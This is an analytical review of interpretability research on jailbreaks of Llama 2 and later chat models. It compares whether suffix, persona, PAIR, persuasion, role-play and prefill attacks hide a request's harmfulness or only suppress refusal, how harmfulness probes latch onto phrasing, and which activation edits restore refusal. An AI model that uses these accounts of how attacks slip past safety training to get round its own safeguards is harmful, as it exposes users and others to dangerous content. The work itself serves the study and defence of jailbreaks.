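The toy model also can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because a combination is unsafe there only in the sense that the model has learned to output the null token for it. Llama 2 was trained on text about bombs, fraud and their consequences before Meta trained it to refuse anything, so it could still represent a request as harmful even if the request failed to trigger its safety training.

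### Which results conflict

The table lists the main measurements by attack type. "Unclear" means that a study measured something that could be either harmfulness or refusal. The refusal entries describe the evidence each study reports, which is sometimes a single attention head or a list of words.

| Attack type | Study | Token position | Harm still recognised? | Refusal suppressed? | Tested on Llama 2? |
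|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Zhao and colleagues | Last instruction token for harm, last prompt token for refusal | Yes | Generally | Yes for harm, model not named for refusal |
| Suffix | Arditi and colleagues | Last prompt token | Not measured | Yes | No (Qwen 1.8B) |
| Suffix | He and colleagues | Last prompt token | Unclear | No, refusal head at full strength | Yes |
| Suffix | Zhang and colleagues | Last prompt token | Unclear, though they say yes | No, "Sorry" and "cannot" remain | Yes |
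| Suffix | Lin and colleagues | Last prompt token | Unclear, though they say less | Partly | Yes |
| Persona template (GPTFuzzer) | Zhao and colleagues | Last instruction token for harm, last prompt token for refusal | Yes | Generally | Yes for harm, model not named for refusal |
| Persona template (GPTFuzzer) | He and colleagues | Last prompt token | Unclear | Mostly | Yes |
| Evolved persona (AutoDAN) | Zhang and colleagues | Last prompt token | Probably | No, "Sorry" and "cannot" remain | Yes |
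| Evolved persona (AutoDAN) | Lin and colleagues | Last prompt token | Unclear, though they say less | Partly | Yes |
| Automated refinement (PAIR) | He and colleagues | Last prompt token | Unclear | No, refusal head at full strength | Yes |
| Automated refinement (PAIR) | Zhang and colleagues | Last prompt token | Unclear, though they say yes | No, "Sorry" and "cannot" remain | Yes |
| Automated refinement (PAIR) | Lin and colleagues | Last prompt token | Unclear, though they say less | Mostly | Yes |
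| Persuasion | Zhao and colleagues | Last instruction token | Often not | Not stated separately | Yes |
| Stories and task rewrites | He and colleagues | Last prompt token | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial attacks | Jain and colleagues | From the end of the input | Can't be separated from refusal | Yes | No (toy model) |

The PAIR rows conflict the most. Two studies find that PAIR prompts still carry a strong refusal signal, while the third finds that they are closer to harmless prompts than the prompts from any other attack it tested. All three studies used Llama 2 7B and took their measurements at the end of the prompt.

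The results in the suffix rows conflict in a similar way. Two studies of Llama 2 still found signs of refusal, but Arditi and colleagues found almost none in Qwen, and Lin and colleagues' result is in between. The results in the AutoDAN rows differ in the same way, but less sharply.

The two studies' results agree most closely on GPTFuzzer templates. Both suggest that the templates weaken refusal, and Zhao and colleagues also report that Llama 2 still recognizes harmful requests when the templates are used. The persuasion result concerns a different attack, so it doesn't contradict this.

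Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2 still recognises harm in prompts with adversarial suffixes, while Lin and colleagues claim that successful attacks look harmless. They may both be right, because they measured at different tokens and a prompt can look harmful at one and acceptable at the other. The conflict over PAIR is harder to resolve. None of these studies measured PAIR prompts at the last instruction token, so they don't show whether Llama 2 still recognises the harm in them.

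## Why can two measurements of the same jailbreak disagree?

Two studies of Llama 2 7B chat seem to contradict each other about prompts that disguise a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues found that every successful GPTFuzzer template still looked harmful at the last instruction token. He and colleagues found that stories and task rewrites looked safe at the last prompt token in every layer. The difference in attacks explains part of the conflict, but not all of it, because He and colleagues also tested GPTFuzzer and found that its prompts looked safe in the early layers and close to the boundary between safe and harmful in the late ones. The most likely reasons for the remaining disagreement are that the two teams read different tokens and compared the prompts with different examples.

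### Which token each study measured

When a measurement at the last prompt token classifies a jailbreak prompt as safe, the result may reflect only that Llama 2 is about to answer. If so, it can't distinguish an attack that hid the harm from one that only stopped the refusal, because the model answers in both cases.

Chua and colleagues measured each signal at its own token, using successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested PAIR, the DAN persona prompt, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in code. The table shows the pattern in a late layer of Llama 3.1.

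| Attack | Harmfulness at the last instruction token | Refusal at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low |
| PAIR | Low | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low |

DAN looks safe and PAIR looks harmful at the last prompt token, but the reverse is true at the last instruction token. CodeAttack looks safe at both, so the safe readings that He and colleagues found for coding rewrites on Llama 2 may not come from acceptance alone.

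Failed attacks in the samples could explain why some studies found a strong refusal signal in PAIR prompts on Llama 2. But Chua and colleagues used only successful attacks, and their result suggests that, at least in Llama 3.1, a PAIR prompt can leave the refusal signal high and still get an answer. The readings changed again once the model began to write. Where each attack's signals peaked in the answer, DAN and PAIR both looked like ordinary harmful answers.

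The last instruction token also falls in different kinds of text in different attacks. In the examples that Zhao and colleagues print, the template prompt ends with the harmful request, the suffix prompt with gibberish, and the persuasion prompt with an assurance that the discussion is purely educational. The token's hidden state can draw on the whole message but may reflect the nearest sentence most strongly, which would make templates look more harmful than persuasion even if the model understood both equally well.

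The Llama 2 detector flagged every successful suffix prompt as harmful, even though the prompts ended in gibberish. This suggests that the nearest words are not the whole explanation, but the detector also flags most unfamiliar text. A better test would put the same request at the start, middle and end of one template and check whether its harmfulness score changes.

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* avoids the problem by averaging over the request's own tokens, wherever they are in the prompt. It compares harmful requests with harmless counterparts, first without role-play and then with the same role-play text around both. If *r* is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states without role-play and *δ* is the difference with it, the measure is

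$$\rho=\frac{\delta\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. For example, if *r* is (2, 0) and *δ* is (1.5, 1), *ρ* is 0.75.

In the late layers of three models, from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, successful role-play prompts had harm scores of 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens just before the answer. Role-play prompts that the models refused scored 0.26 to 0.30 at those template tokens. The successful prompts therefore scored high at one position and low at the other, similar to the conflict on Llama 2.

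The high score at the request is weaker evidence that the model recognizes the request as harmful than it seems. The request's tokens contain the harmful words, so part of the score difference may come simply from swapping those words for harmless ones. These tokens also come before the wrapper's closing instructions, so the score there can't reflect any effect of those instructions.

### Probes can learn the form of a request

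Even at the same token, two probes can disagree because they learned from different examples. Suppose a hidden state contains just two numbers, one for how harmful the request is and one for how much it sounds like a direct command. This invented example has two kinds of training prompt and one jailbreak:

| Prompt | Harm | Imperative form | Probe score (harm + form − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training request | 1 | 1 | +1 |
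| Harmless training request | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Jailbreak | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The probe classifies every training request correctly, but it classifies the jailbreak as safe even though the jailbreak's harm value is still 1. Only the form of the request changed, from a command to a story.

A probe that computes 2 × harm − 1 would do equally well on the training requests but give the jailbreak +1. The training data can't show which probe is right, because harm and form always occur together there. The probe in the table can also give a false alarm. It would score a harmless request with harm 0 and form 1.5 at +0.5.

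The two Llama 2 studies probably have different versions of this problem. He et al. used safe rewrites of the harmful requests that kept a similar form, so form was of little use to their probes in telling the two apart. The probes could instead have learned to detect words such as "protect", which would make a jailbreak framed as a lesson in prevention look safer. They could also have learned to detect an upcoming refusal.

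Zhao and colleagues took most of their harmful examples from collections of direct requests. Their harmless examples came from Alpaca and XSTest. The XSTest questions sound alarming but are innocent, so including them should make it harder for alarming words alone to produce a high harmfulness score. But a template that ends with a word-for-word AdvBench request resembles the harmful examples in both form and content, which may partly explain why all the successful templates scored as harmful.

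Comparing the jailbreak with a harmless request in the same wrapper removes much of this confusion. In the invented example, the harmless request would be at (0, −0.5). Subtracting it from the jailbreak at (1, −0.5) cancels the form and leaves only the harm, (1, 0). *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* makes this kind of comparison, but it depends on well-matched pairs. The paper's harmless counterparts were not independently validated, and at least two of those for AdvBench were faulty.

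### How probes do on unfamiliar prompts

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that harmfulness probes learn this kind of shortcut. It tested probes trained on the last token's hidden state in seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Accuracy was always above 98% on new prompts from the training collections, but often collapsed on prompts from other collections.

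For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca datasets was 99.4% accurate on data like its training data. It classified only 15.2% of AdvBench requests and 7.5% of HarmBench requests as harmful, but correctly classified 94.2% of the harmless instructions in another collection. One likely reason is that the harmful training examples were mainly questions and the harmless ones mainly instructions. AdvBench consists largely of instructions, so a probe that treated instructions as harmless would produce roughly this pattern.

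Wang and colleagues then tested for the reverse error, where a probe classifies harmless requests as harmful. They trained probes to separate AdvBench from Alpaca and had GPT-4o write harmless versions of the AdvBench requests that kept their structure, such as asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. The Llama 3.1 8B probe correctly classified only 20.6% of them as harmless, but 96.0% after GPT-4o paraphrased them. Since the requests were harmless both times, the probe must have relied heavily on phrasing. Some of the substitutions were strange ("lauder clothes" for "launder money"), which may have added errors, but odd wording is unlikely to explain such a large change.

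Simple word counts were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, nearly as good as the probes. A probe on the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 97.9% accurate. High accuracy on a standard collection is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found an understanding of harm.

When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a request was safe, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 99.8% of AdvBench and 99.5% of HarmBench, so it could judge the requests that the probes misclassified. A probe classifying a request as safe therefore can't establish that a model is unable to recognise harm. However, the model may not make the same judgement when it isn't asked, because the question itself may prompt it to work out the answer.

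These experiments did not include Llama 2 or a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token. Zhao and colleagues provide evidence on both in their appendix. They tested Latent Guard, their harmfulness detector, on text from eight unsafe categories in an OpenAI moderation dataset, which contains many statements rather than requests. They then added a few examples from the relevant category (around 50, for instance) to the examples that define the harmful centre. The table gives the range of accuracy across the eight categories.

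| Model behind the detector | Original examples | With examples from the category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 79.8% to 94.1% | 80.5% to 100% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25.0% to 52.9% | 83.3% to 96.4% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 20.0% to 50.9% | 83.3% to 94.7% |

In Llama 3 and Qwen2, much of the text went from appearing harmless to appearing harmful when only the reference examples changed, not the models. Llama 2's detector did well from the start, but these eight categories contain only unsafe text, and the same detector had wrongly flagged most safe messages in ToxicChat. It could therefore be accurate here because it flags anything unusual. Since the categories contain no safe text to test this, the gains in the other two models may also have come with some extra false alarms on safe text.

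More varied training data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a harm probe on AdvBench and Alpaca in small models. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the probe's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.97 for AdvBench requests but only 0.49 for the unsafe questions in XSTest. Adding other sources of harmful text raised the probe's sensitivity, but also raised its false alarm rate on XSTest's safe questions from 12% to 64%.

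Later work by Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, showed on Llama 3 8B that concept-based jailbreak detection can itself be misled.

### Which prompts count as successes

Llama 2 chat rarely answers harmful requests, so studies of successful jailbreaks often have small and unusual samples, such as the six PAIR successes in the tests by Lin and colleagues. The requests the model does answer may have been borderline from the start.

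Suppose 90 of 100 requests have a harm reading of 0.9 and the other 10, which are borderline, have a reading of 0.1. If an attack changes none of these readings and succeeds on five requests of each kind, the average reading is 0.82 across all the requests but 0.5 across the successes. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that the attack hid some of the harm. Comparing each jailbreak with the plain version of the same request avoids this mistake.

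The definition of success also changes which prompts are in the sample. He and colleagues checked successes by hand, so they could include answers that begin with an apology but then provide the harmful content. Zhao and colleagues measured refusal by searching for refusal phrases. That method would count those answers as refusals and might exclude the prompts that produced them from a set of successes.

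Prompts that lead to an apology first also have different hidden states. He and colleagues found that, at the same level of activity in the refusal and affirmation heads, these prompts scored as less safe on the probe than prompts that led to a direct answer. Excluding the apology-first prompts would make successful jailbreaks look safer on average, so a researcher could get a different result from identical hidden states by changing the judge.

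Phrase matching can also count harmless answers as successes. This is especially likely with persuasion, because a reworded request for hacking advice may produce a general lecture on cybersecurity. Phrase matching would count the lecture as a success because it contains no apology, but a low harmfulness score for the prompt could be correct. If Zhao and colleagues selected their successes by phrase matching, some of the persuasion prompts that Latent Guard missed on Llama 2 may have produced harmless answers, and reading the answers would show how many did.

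### Information that the model may not use

A probe can detect information about harm that has little effect on whether the model refuses. In an extreme case, the prefill attack forces the model's answer to begin with an agreeable phrase but leaves the prompt unchanged. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so every hidden state in the prompt is the same with and without the attack. A probe on those states therefore gives the same result even if the attack stops the model from refusing.

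In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Kwon found that the attack reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The probe's average score was 0.975 for requests the model answered under attack, about the same as the 0.966 for requests it refused without the attack. The information the probe detects was still present, but it no longer determined whether the model refused.

The harm reading still helped to predict which requests the model would refuse under a weaker version of the attack, when it refused 41 and answered 29. In pairs of one refused and one answered request, the probe's harm reading was higher for the refused one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 70 requests, differences in topic or severity could account for some of this.

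The probe read the last prompt token, so what Kwon calls harm may partly be a signal that the model was about to refuse. The last instruction token, which Zhao and colleagues used, is a better place to look for harm, but a reading there doesn't show what Llama 2 does with the information. Adding their harmfulness direction made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests, though far fewer than adding the refusal direction did. A high harmfulness score on a jailbroken prompt may therefore reflect a signal that normally has little effect on whether Llama 2 refuses.

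### An experiment that could separate the two hypotheses

The best test would change one signal at a time in a jailbroken run. For each successful jailbreak, a researcher would also run the plain version of the request, which the model refuses. They would then set the harmfulness part of the jailbreak's hidden state to its value in the plain run and leave everything else alone:

$$h'=h_{\text{jailbreak}}+\big((h_{\text{plain}}-h_{\text{jailbreak}})\cdot\hat v\big)\,\hat v$$

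Here *v̂* is the harmfulness direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, the first for harmfulness and the second for everything else. If the plain request is at (3, 4) and the jailbreak is at (1, 0.5), the edit moves the jailbreak to (3, 0.5). If the jailbreak is already at (3, 0.5), the edit does nothing. This is an advantage over ordinary steering, which can cause a refusal by adding more harmfulness than the plain request had.

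In a separate run, the researcher would do the same with the refusal direction at the template's closing tokens. The two hypotheses, and a combination of them, predict different results:

| What the jailbreak did | Harmfulness restored alone | Refusal restored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hid the harm | Model refuses again | Model refuses again |
| Stopped refusal but left the harm visible | Model still answers | Model refuses again |
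| Both | Model mostly still answers | Model refuses again |

Restoring refusal should work in every case, so it mainly checks that this kind of edit can change the answer. The harmfulness edit distinguishes between the hypotheses. If it fails, its size tells the last two rows apart, because a large edit means the jailbreak had also weakened the harmfulness signal.

No study appears to have run both parts on a jailbroken Llama 2 chat model. JBShield comes closest, but the "toxic" direction it adds promotes words such as "Sorry" in Llama 2, so adding that direction can't restore only harmfulness.

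*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* covers roughly the refusal half in newer models. It restored the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the tokens just before the answer. At the best settings, the models refused every request in the groups where role-play had removed refusal. Those settings came from a search on the same requests, so the 100% refusal rate is probably optimistic. In a related experiment, edits that reversed the effect of adding a fictional scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and 87.4 in Gemma 2. A test on Llama 2 would therefore also need to measure refusals of harmless requests.

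Kwon tried versions of both edits under the prefill attack on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Adding the harm direction while the model wrote its answer restored refusal on 42% of new requests, compared with 13% for random directions of the same size. Copying in the model's own refusing state restored it on 74%, compared with 0% for a random control. But prefill can't hide the harm in the prompt, so the harm direction's partial success doesn't show that the model had failed to detect that harm. The edit could have worked by strengthening an existing harm signal, or by adding some refusal signal along with it.

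Another of Kwon's controls shows that a larger edit can be misleading. Replacing the whole hidden state at the start of the answer with an average from harmful prompts restored refusal to 100%, but so did an average from harmless prompts, because the edit itself disrupted the attack.

The choice of layer would also matter on Llama 2. If the harmfulness and refusal directions overlap in the middle layers, as they do in Llama 3.1, restoring one there would also restore much of the other. An edit in the late layers may come too late to affect whether the model refuses. Layer 9 is a sensible layer to try first if the two directions do not overlap much there, because steering with the harmfulness direction worked best at that layer on Llama 2.
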